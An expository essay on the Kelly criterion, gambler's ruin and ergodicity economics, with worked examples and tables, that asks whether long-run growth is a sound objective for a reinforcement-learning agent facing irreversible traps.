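# Ergodicity economics, the Kelly criterion and irreversible loss: is long-run growth the right objective for an agent that faces traps?

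## Averages, ruin and states that cannot be left

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, is the rule of betting the fraction of your wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Over a long series of bets, this fraction also makes wealth grow fastest. Ergodicity economics, a research programme that the physicist Ole Peters began in 2011, applies a similar idea to economic decisions in general. Its central claim is that a person who lives through a single history should judge a gamble by what it does to wealth over time, not by an average over everything that might have happened. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, each outcome has a number that expresses how much a person prefers it, and the best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted mean of those numbers.

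In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a program that steers a robot can make a mistake that no later good behaviour can repair, much as a gambler can lose all their money. Gamblers and computer scientists use different terms for such losses, and two games of chance introduce most of these terms.

### A favourable bet that shrinks wealth

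A player starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the player's current money by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) used this game in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* to show how much an average can differ from what happens to one person.

After one toss the player holds either $150 or $60, and the mean of the two is $105. After two tosses the four equally likely histories end at $225, $90, $90 and $36, with a mean of $110.25. Every round multiplies the mean by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so after T rounds it is $100 × 1.05^T. This mean is an *ensemble average*, or expected value, which is the mean over all possible outcomes at one moment, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The ensemble can be pictured as a huge crowd of players, each with a separate coin, whose fortunes are averaged after each toss.

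By that measure the game is excellent, but a single player who keeps playing is almost certain to lose. Even after two tosses, only one of the four possible histories ends above $100. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters explains this by distinguishing a head and a tail that fall to two people from a head and a tail that one person gets in sequence. Two players who start with $100 each end up with $150 and $60, an average gain of $5. One player who throws heads and then tails goes from $100 to $150 to $90, and one who throws tails first goes from $100 to $60 to $90. A head and a tail together therefore reduce wealth by 10%, or about 5% a round, since the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.949. As the number of tosses grows, the share of heads approaches one half, so with probability one the player's wealth shrinks at this rate in the long run.

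The gap grows with time. After 100 rounds the expected value is about $13,000, while a player with exactly 50 heads has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which has a probability of about 14%. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of being ahead is roughly one in 7,000. More than half of the expected value after 100 rounds comes from players who throw at least 71 heads. Only about one player in 60,000 does this, but a player with exactly 71 heads holds about $117 million.

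A *time average* is the mean of a quantity along one endless history. The time average of the player's dollar gains is not very informative, because a gain of $50 increases wealth by 50% for a player with $100 but by 0.005% for a player with a million. Logarithms solve this problem by turning the multiplication of wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 into the addition of 0.405 or −0.511, which can be averaged in the ordinary way. The *growth rate* is the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth along one history. In the coin game it is half of 0.405 minus half of 0.511, or −0.053 per round, which corresponds to the factor of 0.949.

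A quantity is *ergodic* if its time average equals its ensemble average. Peters and Gell-Mann also require its expected value to stay constant from one round to the next. Wealth in the coin game meets neither condition. The change in the logarithm of wealth meets both, because its expected value is −0.053 in every round and its average over any single history converges to −0.053 with probability one. According to the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, physicists first asked in the 1870s whether an expected value reflects what happens over time.

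The problem with expected wealth here comes from *multiplicative dynamics*, in which each round multiplies the player's wealth, so gains and losses compound. Suppose instead that heads pays $50 and tails costs $40 regardless of the player's wealth, which makes the dynamics additive. The expected change is then +$5 a round, and the average change per round over one long history also converges to +$5. The player should accept the bet on either calculation.

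Neither version contains ruin in the strict sense. A player who loses 40% always keeps the other 60%, so wealth in the multiplicative game can become tiny but never reach zero. (A player free to choose the stake can even make the game profitable over time, by playing each round with only a quarter of their wealth.) The additive version avoids ruin only by assuming, unrealistically, that the player can always borrow. Three tails in a row would leave a player who began with $100 owing $20, and play would stop there if nobody lent them money.

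### Gambler's ruin

*Ruin* is the event that wealth, or some other budget, reaches a level from which play cannot continue. In the classic model, a gambler starts with i units and bets one unit in each round, winning a unit with probability p and losing one with probability q = 1 − p, independently of earlier rounds. Play ends when the fortune reaches zero or a target of N units. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, solves the model by considering the two outcomes of the first bet, and the argument takes only a few lines of algebra.

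Write u(i) for the probability that a gambler who now holds i units eventually goes broke. At the two ends the answer is clear: u(0) = 1 and u(N) = 0. Anywhere between them the next bet moves the gambler up to i + 1 or down to i − 1, and from there the game continues as if it had just begun. So

u(i) = p × u(i + 1) + q × u(i − 1).

Because p and q add up to one, u(i) on the left is the same as p × u(i) + q × u(i). Moving the terms with p to one side and the terms with q to the other gives

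u(i + 1) − u(i) = r × [u(i) − u(i − 1)], where r = q/p.

In words, each step up the ladder changes the probability of ruin by r times as much as the step below it. If D stands for the change over the lowest step, u(1) − u(0), then the change from k to k + 1 units is D × r^k. Adding all the steps from 0 to N must give u(N) − u(0) = −1. The sum of the powers of r from r^0 to r^(N−1) is (1 − r^N)/(1 − r), provided r is not 1, and therefore D = −(1 − r)/(1 − r^N). Adding only the steps from i to N gives −u(i) = D × (r^i − r^N)/(1 − r). Putting the value of D into this last equation leaves

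u(i) = (r^i − r^N)/(1 − r^N).

Letting N grow without bound gives the case of a gambler who has no target and plays for as long as the money lasts against an opponent with unlimited funds. If p is greater than one half, r is less than 1, so r^N tends to 0 and the probability of ruin becomes r^i.

With p = 0.6, r is 2/3 and the gambler has a large advantage, gaining 0.2 units per bet on average. A gambler who starts with 5 units still goes broke with probability (2/3)^5, or 13%. With 10 units, the probability is 1.7%. The table also covers other starting fortunes and a smaller advantage, p = 0.55.

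| Starting units | Ruin at p = 0.55 | Ruin at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | 37% | 13% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Each additional unit of reserve multiplies the probability of ruin by r, so the probability falls exponentially as the reserve grows. The risk depends on how many stakes the bankroll covers. A gambler with $100 and a 60% chance of winning each bet faces a 1.7% risk of ruin when betting $10 at a time and a 13% risk when betting $20. The larger stake also doubles the expected gain per round, from $2 to $4. Sigman applies the same formula to an insurance company that earns $1 a day and on some days pays out a claim of $2. Its reserve rises or falls by $1 each day, like the fortune of a gambler making $1 bets. A company that takes in more than it pays out on average can still fail if it starts with too small a reserve.

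In a fair game, with p = 0.5, r equals 1 and all the steps have the same size. The probability of ruin is then 1 − i/N, which tends to 1 as the opponent's funds grow. Ruin is therefore certain against unlimited funds, as it is whenever p is below one half. *Gambler’s ruin*, a set of lecture notes for a University of Leeds module, gives the expected length of a fair game as i × (N − i) rounds. A gambler who brings 10 units against an opponent's 990 goes broke with probability 99%, but the game lasts 9,900 rounds on average. Against unlimited funds the expected length is infinite, even though the game is sure to end. The game ends sooner when the casino has an edge. At p = 0.49, ten units last 500 rounds on average.

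Throughout this time, the gambler's expected wealth in the fair game stays at exactly 10 units. Fewer and fewer gamblers survive, but the survivors' fortunes grow enough to offset the losses of those who are ruined, so the ensemble average alone does not show that anyone has been ruined.

### The same problem for a learning agent

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model the world as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so the past matters only through its effect on the current state. Gambler's ruin can be modelled this way, with the gambler's fortune as the state and the size of the bet as the action.

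A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, such as "always bet one unit". The *expected return* of a policy is the ensemble average of the total reward it collects. Often a discount applies, so that a reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γ^n, where γ is between 0 and 1. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that maximizing expected return is the standard textbook goal, and they question it for the same reasons that Peters questions expected wealth.

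An *absorbing state* is a state that a process never leaves once it enters. Gambler's ruin has two, zero and the target N, and only zero is a loss. A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent can no longer reach the best long-run reward. Traps need not be absorbing states. A wheeled robot that has rolled down a staircase can still explore the whole lower floor, but it is in a trap if its work is upstairs.

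A trap does not have to involve money. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step on the road. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. On a single trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average and the detour earns 80. However, a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Destruction is an absorbing state, and a robot that enters it loses all its future deliveries. The expected return over many trips includes this loss, which a comparison of points per trip leaves out.

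The delivery robot's designers might know about the 1%, but a learning agent often has to find out the transition probabilities by acting. *Regret*, which measures how well it does this, is the shortfall of the learner's reward against that of a reference policy that knows more. The choice of reference policy varies. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) compares the learner with the best informed policy and counts it as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

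One move into a trap makes that impossible. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states. In the starting state, action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action b sends the agent to the second state, where it stays forever and earns 0 whatever it does. Suppose an agent collects 10 points and then tries b. Its regret is 990 after 1,000 steps and 1,990 after 2,000, and no amount of learning slows the increase. If the second state instead returned the agent to the first after one step, the agent would lose only one point by trying b and could use what it learned from then on.

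Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. One common form of this assumption is also called ergodicity, which can confuse readers from economics. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an ergodic Markov decision process as one in which the agent returns to its starting state regardless of its policy. An environment with a trap is never ergodic in that sense. Unless qualified in this way, "ergodic" will mean that the two averages are equal for some quantity, such as the change in the logarithm of wealth.

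Bettors have a well-developed method for avoiding ruin. They stake a fraction of their money on each bet, choose that fraction for long-run growth, and so never risk all of it. The delivery robot has no bankroll to divide. It must either enter the crowd or take the detour, and it may not know the odds. Does long-run growth also give such an agent a principled objective in a world with traps?

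## The Kelly criterion: betting for the fastest long-run growth

John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, took his problem from communication theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information and proved that, with suitable coding, a sender can transmit at this rate with as few errors as desired. Kelly wanted to know whether the rate means anything when nobody uses a code. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), he answered by imagining a gambler with a private wire. The wire carries the results of baseball games between two equally matched teams, early enough for the gambler to bet on them at even money.

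If the wire never makes an error, the gambler can safely bet everything on each game. The wire carries one bit of information per game, and the gambler's money doubles each time.

Now suppose the wire is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 2p per bet, but the wire's first error leaves the gambler with nothing. With p = 0.6, expected wealth after ten bets is 6.2 times the starting sum, while the chance of having any money left is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. All the expected value comes from the one gambler in 165 who wins every bet and holds 1,024 times the starting sum.

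### The stake with the highest growth rate

Suppose instead that the gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every game. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets with W wins and L losses, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

(W/N) × log(1 + f) + (L/N) × log(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N tends to p and L/N tends to q with probability one. The long-run growth rate is therefore

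g(f) = p × log(1 + f) + q × log(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth on a single bet, so maximizing it one bet at a time also maximizes growth over an endless series. The slope of g, p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), is zero when p × (1 − f) = q × (1 + f), which gives f = p − q.

With p = 0.6 the best stake is 20% of wealth. The growth rate is then 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020, or about 2.0% per bet, and wealth doubles in about 34 bets. Six wins and four losses, in any order, increase wealth by 22%.

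The same formula answers Kelly's original question. With logarithms to base 2, the growth rate at the best stake is 1 + p × log p + q × log q, which is exactly Shannon's rate for this wire. At p = 0.6, the wire carries 0.029 bits per game, and the gambler's money grows at a rate of 0.029 doublings per game. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, extend this link to statistical testing, where a statistician bets repeatedly against a hypothesis and treats a growing fortune as evidence that the hypothesis is false. They prove that the best achievable growth rate depends on how far the true probabilities diverge from those the hypothesis allows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the hypothesis is that it is fair, the best rate is again 0.029 bits per toss.

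Many bets do not pay even money. If a winning bet pays b units for each unit staked, the growth rate becomes p × log(1 + bf) + q × log(1 − f), and the same calculation gives a best stake of (bp − q)/b. The numerator is the *edge*, the expected gain per unit staked. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean therefore summarize the rule as edge divided by odds.

Two bets with the same edge can therefore have very different Kelly stakes. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, compares bets with a 14% edge. The Kelly stake is 14% of wealth for a bet that wins 57% of the time at even money, but only 2.8% for one that wins 19% of the time at 5 to 1. His most extreme example is a lottery in which unpopular numbers give the player an edge of 82.7%. Nearly all of that edge comes from prizes the player will almost certainly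 never win, and the Kelly stake is $65 for someone with $10 million.

The Kelly formula needs one more adjustment for Peters and Gell-Mann's coin game, in which heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%, because a losing player keeps part of the stake. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the best fraction of wealth to stake as (bp − aq)/(ab), where each unit staked gains b with probability p or loses a with probability q. For this game, the fraction is (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.5 × 0.4), or 25%.

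This result can be checked with a little algebra. If a player puts a fraction f of their wealth into each round and holds back the rest, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by (1 + 0.5f) × (1 − 0.4f), which equals 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f². This is largest at f = 0.25 and returns to 1 at f = 0.5. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds. Its middle column gives the result of exactly 50 heads, which is also the median.

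| Share of wealth in the game | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $149 | $165 |
| 25% | $186 | $346 |
| 40% | $149 | $724 |
| 50% | $100 | $1,181 |
| 75% | $15 | $3,970 |
| 100% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

In the table, expected wealth keeps rising as the player puts a larger share of their wealth into each round, while median wealth peaks at 25% and then falls. A share of 40% gives the same growth rate as 10%, but much larger swings. Above 50%, wealth shrinks in the long run even though every round has a positive expected gain.

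Kelly chose the logarithm because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because it describes how much a gambler enjoys money. For contrast, he described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's winnings add up in dollars, so he should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected value. Kelly also conceded that if play stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson later used this point to attack the whole approach.

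### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet in a fixed way. He left open whether a more flexible strategy, such as one that changes the stake after a run of losses, could do better. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, answered this for independent repetitions of the same game, with a finite number of possible outcomes and money that can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts.

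A rival's expected logarithmic growth at each bet never exceeds the Kelly bettor's. If the rival's shortfalls add up without limit, the rival's strategy is called essentially different. Breiman proved that the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to such a rival's grows without limit, with probability one. A rival who makes a few odd bets and then follows Kelly is not essentially different, and may stay ahead forever by luck. The theorem also covers strategies that depend on past results, and the game need not be favourable.

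The bet with p = 0.6 shows why such rivals cannot win. Let the rival stake any fraction f while the Kelly bettor stakes 20% on the same game. A win multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's by (1 + f)/1.2, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − f)/0.8. The expected multiplier is

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 0.5 × (1 + f) + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 1.

The result does not depend on the rival's choice of f, so no stake, even one adapted to earlier results, makes the expected ratio rise. If both start with the same amount, the rival therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten times as much as the Kelly bettor. The logarithm of the ratio falls on average whenever f differs from 20%, and over a long series of bets this reduces the ratio to zero. A bettor who stakes everything still has the highest expected wealth after any number of bets.

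Breiman's other main result is that, in a favourable game, Kelly betting takes fewer bets on average to reach a target fortune than any essentially different strategy, once the target is large enough. The proof requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all whole multiples of a single number, which is usually true of ordinary games with rational odds and probabilities. Thorp approximates the expected number of bets as the logarithm of the target multiple divided by the growth rate. With p = 0.6, multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes about 343 bets at the Kelly stake and about 459 at half that stake.

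Both theorems describe limiting behaviour, and other strategies can be better for a particular deadline or target. Thorp gives the example of a player who must multiply their money by 1,024 in ten even-money bets. The only way to do this is to stake everything each time, so the Kelly bettor has no chance. Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for a fixed target, though he conjectured that a player close to the target should bet just enough to reach it with one win.

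The Kelly stake's advantage over other stakes can also take a very long time to show. Thorp considers a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, a bettor who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% on the same tosses. After 160,000 tosses, the chance is about 98%. A blackjack player with such a small edge could play for years without seeing that the Kelly stake is better than a nearby one.

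### Deep falls without ruin

A Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose it all. As f approaches 1, log(1 − f) falls without limit, so even a tiny chance of total loss outweighs any possible gain. For a single two-outcome bet, the stake formula can also be written as p − q/b, which *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes is always less than the probability of winning. Casinos' minimum bets make ruin possible again, but Thorp considers the probability negligible if the minimum is small compared with the gambler's initial capital.

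But staking only a fraction of wealth does not by itself make a bettor safe. Thorp extends the word "ruin" to cover wealth that eventually falls below any positive amount with probability one, which happens to anyone who keeps betting too much. For an even-money bet with a 0.53 probability of winning, the Kelly stake is 6% of wealth, and repeatedly staking more than about 12% leads to ruin in this sense. With a 0.6 probability of winning, the limit is about 39%.

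Even at the right stake, a Kelly bettor can expect deep falls in wealth. Thorp calculates the probability of such falls with a continuous model, in which bets are very small and very frequent. The calculation resembles gambler's ruin, with the logarithm of wealth in place of the number of units. If this logarithm grows by g on average per unit of time, with variance v, the probability of ever falling to a fraction a of initial wealth is a^(2g/v).

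To find g and v, let the investment have a mean return m and a variance s² per unit of time, and let cash earn no interest. A stake f then gives g = mf − s²f²/2 and v = s²f². Growth is fastest at f = m/s², which is the Kelly stake in this model. For someone who bets c times that amount, 2g/v simplifies to 2/c − 1, so

probability of ever falling to a fraction a = a^(2/c − 1), for c between 0 and 2.

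Betting a fixed multiple c of the Kelly stake gives a growth rate of c × (2 − c) times the maximum. When c is below 1, this is called *fractional Kelly*.

| Multiple of the Kelly stake (c) | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
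| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At full Kelly, the chance of ever falling to a given fraction of initial wealth equals that fraction, so a bettor has a 50% chance of losing half their initial wealth at some point. The same odds apply from every later level of wealth. Someone who has turned $100 into $1 million has a 50% chance of later falling to $500,000. Half Kelly cuts the chance of a halving to 12.5% and keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. Thorp says most blackjack players and investors he knows of prefer this tradeoff. Half Kelly also leaves a margin for error if the bettor has overestimated the odds.

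Betting more than the Kelly stake reduces both growth and security. For example, a bettor at 1.5 times the Kelly stake grows at the same rate as one at half the Kelly stake, but is more than six times as likely to lose half their money. Ziemba and MacLean therefore regard the Kelly stake as an upper limit.

A bettor can also limit the risk of large losses directly. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) describes fractional Kelly as an ad hoc remedy and instead maximizes growth while capping the probability of a given loss. One example keeps the chance that wealth ever falls more than 30% below its starting level under 10%. In the continuous model with a single risky investment, this limit allows about 27% of the Kelly stake and keeps about 46% of the Kelly growth rate.

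The falls in wealth can be largest when a bet is very good. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of wealth. One loss takes 98% of the bettor's money, and the chance of at least one loss over 252 bets is 92%. Each win almost doubles the bettor's wealth, so six wins in a row more than make up for a loss, but only if the bettor can still place those bets at the same odds.

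The continuous model can also be dangerous, because its Kelly stake can exceed the investor's whole wealth. Using rough estimates for Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, Thorp calculates that a Kelly investor should hold 6.2 times their wealth in its shares, mostly with borrowed money. He advises against this because the model assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can sell at any moment as they fall. In October 1987 the S&P 500 share index fell by 23% in one day. A fall of that size would cost an investor with 6.2 times their wealth in shares about 143% of that wealth. If the investor's model had included such a fall, even with a very small probability, the Kelly stake would have been below 4.4 times wealth, since anything higher could lead to total loss. Maximizing expected log wealth protects an investor only from the ruinous outcomes that their model includes.

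### Growth bettors over 700 bets

Ziemba reports a simulation that shows both the attraction and the drawback of Kelly betting. Each simulated bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, all with a 14% edge but at different odds. The table summarizes 1,000 runs.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Highest final wealth | $483,883 | $111,770 |
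| Runs that end above $500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs that end above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that end above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Full Kelly gives about twice the median wealth of half Kelly and is far more likely to produce a very large fortune. But 13% of full Kelly bettors finish no richer than they began, and the unluckiest one loses more than 98% of their money despite making 700 favourable bets.

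Ziemba, MacLean and Thorp all recommend the Kelly criterion but acknowledge its drawbacks. Ziemba credits it with reaching large goals quickly and producing high median wealth. It is also easy to apply, because a bettor can find the best stake from current wealth and the current odds, without planning later bets. Its drawbacks are very large short-term bets, concentration in a few investments and, as Ziemba and MacLean stress, great sensitivity to errors in the estimated mean return.

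Thorp supports the method with his own investment record. Over 28 and a half years, his partnership and its successors earned about 20% a year, with a standard deviation of about 6%. These returns also depended on Thorp's skill at finding favourable bets, so they are hard to interpret as evidence for a staking rule.

Ziemba describes a case in which an investor staked far less than the Kelly formula prescribes. Mohnish Pabrai estimated that, over two years, an investment in the company Stewart Enterprises had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba finds the smaller stake reasonable because Pabrai had other opportunities and the probabilities might have been wrong.

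Kelly thought his theory might apply to economic situations beyond gambling, provided people can reinvest their profits and vary how much they risk. Pabrai could do both, but the delivery robot cannot vary its stake.

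## Ergodicity economics: average over time, not over possible outcomes

Kelly advised gamblers to maximize expected log wealth if they can reinvest their winnings, and expected winnings in dollars if they cannot. Ergodicity economics generalizes this approach by using how a person's wealth changes over time to derive the quantity whose expected value they should maximize. In expected utility theory, that quantity depends on the person's preferences instead.

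### From dynamics to a decision rule

Peters and Gell-Mann define a gamble as a list of possible changes in wealth and their probabilities. They argue that nobody can evaluate a gamble from this list alone, because it leaves out how wealth changes over successive gambles. They therefore specify these dynamics first, then find an *ergodicity transformation*, a function of wealth whose changes per round are ergodic. A person then chooses the gamble with the highest expected change in this function per unit of time. Because these changes are ergodic, that gamble also has the highest average change over one endless history.

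In practice, Peters and Gell-Mann look for changes that are independent and have the same probability distribution in every round. By the law of large numbers, the average of such changes converges to their expected value with probability one.

Under additive dynamics, wealth after T rounds is

W(T) = W(0) + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T,

where each D is an independent draw from the same gamble. The changes in wealth already have the required property, so [W(T) − W(0)]/T tends to the expected value of D. The ergodicity transformation is wealth itself, or any increasing straight-line function of it, and the best gamble is the one with the highest expected gain in dollars.

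Under multiplicative dynamics, wealth after T rounds is

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

Changes in dollars now depend on current wealth, so their distribution varies from round to round. As in the coin game, logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T.

The changes in log wealth are independent and have the same distribution, so their average tends to the expected value of ln r. The ergodicity transformation is therefore the logarithm, and the decision rule is Kelly's.

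The better of two gambles can depend on whether the amounts at stake stay fixed or change in proportion to wealth. Suppose a player with $1,000 can choose between two fair coin tosses each round. Gamble A wins $500 or loses $300, and gamble B wins $150 or loses $50. If these amounts stay fixed, A is better because its average gain is $100 a round, against $50 for B. If they change in proportion to wealth, one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 in A and by 1.15 × 0.95 = 1.0925 in B. B is then better because its long-run growth is about 4.5% a round, against 2.5% for A.

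### Utility functions as reflections of circumstances

Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the method to other dynamics in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. They assume that a person prefers one wealth process to another if the first is almost certain to leave the person richer after enough time. To compare such processes, they look for an increasing function v of wealth that has a constant average growth rate.

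For wealth x that moves continuously, they write the change over a short time dt as

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB,

where a(x) is the average rate of change, dB is random noise and b(x) is the size of the fluctuations at wealth x. The fluctuations in v should have the same size at every level of wealth. Because a small change in x changes v by v′(x) times as much, v′(x) × b(x) must be constant. The slope of v is therefore inversely proportional to b(x).

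If b(x) is constant, v is a straight line. If b(x) is proportional to wealth, the slope of v is proportional to 1/x, which makes v the logarithm. If b(x) is proportional to the square root of wealth, v is the square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed as a utility function in 1728.

The average rate of change of v must also be constant. This is true only if a(x) = b(x) × [k + b′(x)/2] for some constant k, and ordinary finances can break this condition. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics as a model for a worker without savings and multiplicative dynamics for someone with substantial investments. But if a person has both a steady salary and investments whose fluctuations are proportional to wealth, the condition requires a(x) to be proportional to wealth too, which the salary prevents. No function of wealth then meets the requirements exactly, although the logarithm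 comes close once the investments are large compared with the salary.

Peters and Adamou can also work backwards from any increasing utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse to dynamics under which maximizing expected utility maximizes long-run growth. On their interpretation, a utility function describes the circumstances people believe they are in, not their personality. In one of their examples, an exponential utility function, which economists would call risk-seeking, matches dynamics in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. Poor people then benefit from taking risks, because those who become rich tend to stay rich.

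Almost any utility function has matching dynamics, so researchers can test this interpretation only if they can establish the dynamics without looking at people's choices. Otherwise they could explain any behaviour by assuming suitable dynamics.

Peters and Adamou sum up their criticism of economics as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". This fairly describes someone with linear utility in the coin game, who accepts every round and almost certainly loses wealth and utility in the long run. But they are wrong to claim that all expected-utility maximizers are guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. In the continuous model that Thorp used, an investor whose utility is −1/wealth stakes half the Kelly amount. This investor's wealth still grows at three-quarters of the maximum rate, so utility rises too.

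Proponents of ergodicity economics apply it well beyond gambling. Peters and Gell-Mann propose to redefine rationality as maximizing the time-average growth of wealth. Peters and Adamou apply the same ideas to insurance, cooperation and inequality. Discussing the coin game, Peters argues that these ideas also help explain conflicts between individuals and the state, because the average wealth of a large group can grow while almost every member becomes poorer. Many economists object that growth is only one of the things a person might want.

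### The St Petersburg game

Peters and Adamou date the programme's real beginning to its treatment of the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. A player buys a ticket and tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $1 if heads comes on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. The expected payout is 1/2 × $1 + 1/4 × $2 + 1/8 × $4 + …. Every term adds 50 cents, so the sum is infinite, and a player who maximizes expected wealth should pay any price. But Peters (2010) notes in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* that people rarely pay more than $10.

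In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and suggested the logarithm as a utility function. Peters arrives at a logarithmic formula without any assumption about what money is worth to people. For a player with wealth w and a ticket price c, the growth rate is

g = 1/2 × ln[(w − c + 1)/w] + 1/4 × ln[(w − c + 2)/w] + 1/8 × ln[(w − c + 4)/w] + …

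This sum is finite as long as the player cannot go bankrupt. A player with $100 can pay up to $4.36 without their wealth shrinking over time. The limit is $5.97 for a player with $1,000 and about $11 for a millionaire.

In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Peters acknowledges that this solution also assumes the player can use any winnings to generate further wealth, which makes the dynamics multiplicative. The rules of the game do not imply this. A ticket pays fixed amounts in dollars, so a player who keeps buying it at the same price faces additive dynamics. The average gain is then infinite, and by this method the player should pay any price, provided they can always borrow.

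Peters replies that over a long enough time a player will face equivalent decisions again, with the same wealth and ticket price. Growth factors can be multiplied in any order, so he can group these rounds together, and g is their average growth rate. The argument works only if the player lives long enough to face many such rounds.

### Bankruptcy and death

The formula for g has no finite value once the ticket costs w + 1 or more, because the worst outcome then bankrupts the player. Maximizing g therefore rules out any bet that could lose everything, as Kelly's rule does, if a safe alternative exists. Peters and Gell-Mann attribute this to zero wealth being an absorbing state under multiplicative dynamics.

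Peters and Gell-Mann use this point against the mathematician Karl Menger, who argued in 1934 that logarithmic utility fails if the payouts grow fast enough, because the game's expected utility is then infinite. They reply that a player would never pay a price that could lead to bankruptcy, but would pay any lower price, even one that might leave them with a single cent. Peters defends this by assuming that the player can enter equivalent lotteries as often as desired and so recover any loss short of bankruptcy. He adds that the solution does not apply if this assumption fails.

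Popular explanations of ergodicity often use Russian roulette. If six people each play one round with one bullet in six chambers, five of them survive on average. One person who plays 20 rounds has only a 2.6% chance of surviving. If death counts as zero wealth, the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity, whatever the prize. It would also be minus infinity with one bullet in a million chambers, so it can't be used to tell which gun is safer. If death does not count as zero wealth, there is no endless history to average over, because the player eventually dies.

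Peters and Gell-Mann mention a related case, a bet on a coin toss after which the player will die whether they win or lose. They write that their methods "are not developed for such a-typical cases". They consider one-off gambles ill-conceived in general, because most decisions affect what a person can do afterwards.

The general theory does not cover ruin either. The earlier gambler, who starts with 10 units and bets one at a time with a 0.6 chance of winning, never goes broke with probability 98.3% and then gains 0.2 units per bet in the long run. With probability 1.7% the gambler is ruined, and the long-run average gain is zero. The expected value of this average is 0.197, which equals neither 0.2 nor zero. Peters and Adamou require the expected value to equal the long-run average, so this process fails their condition. Using another function of wealth would not help, because a ruined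 gambler's wealth never changes again. The function's long-run average growth is therefore zero after ruin, which differs from the survivors' average whenever theirs is positive.

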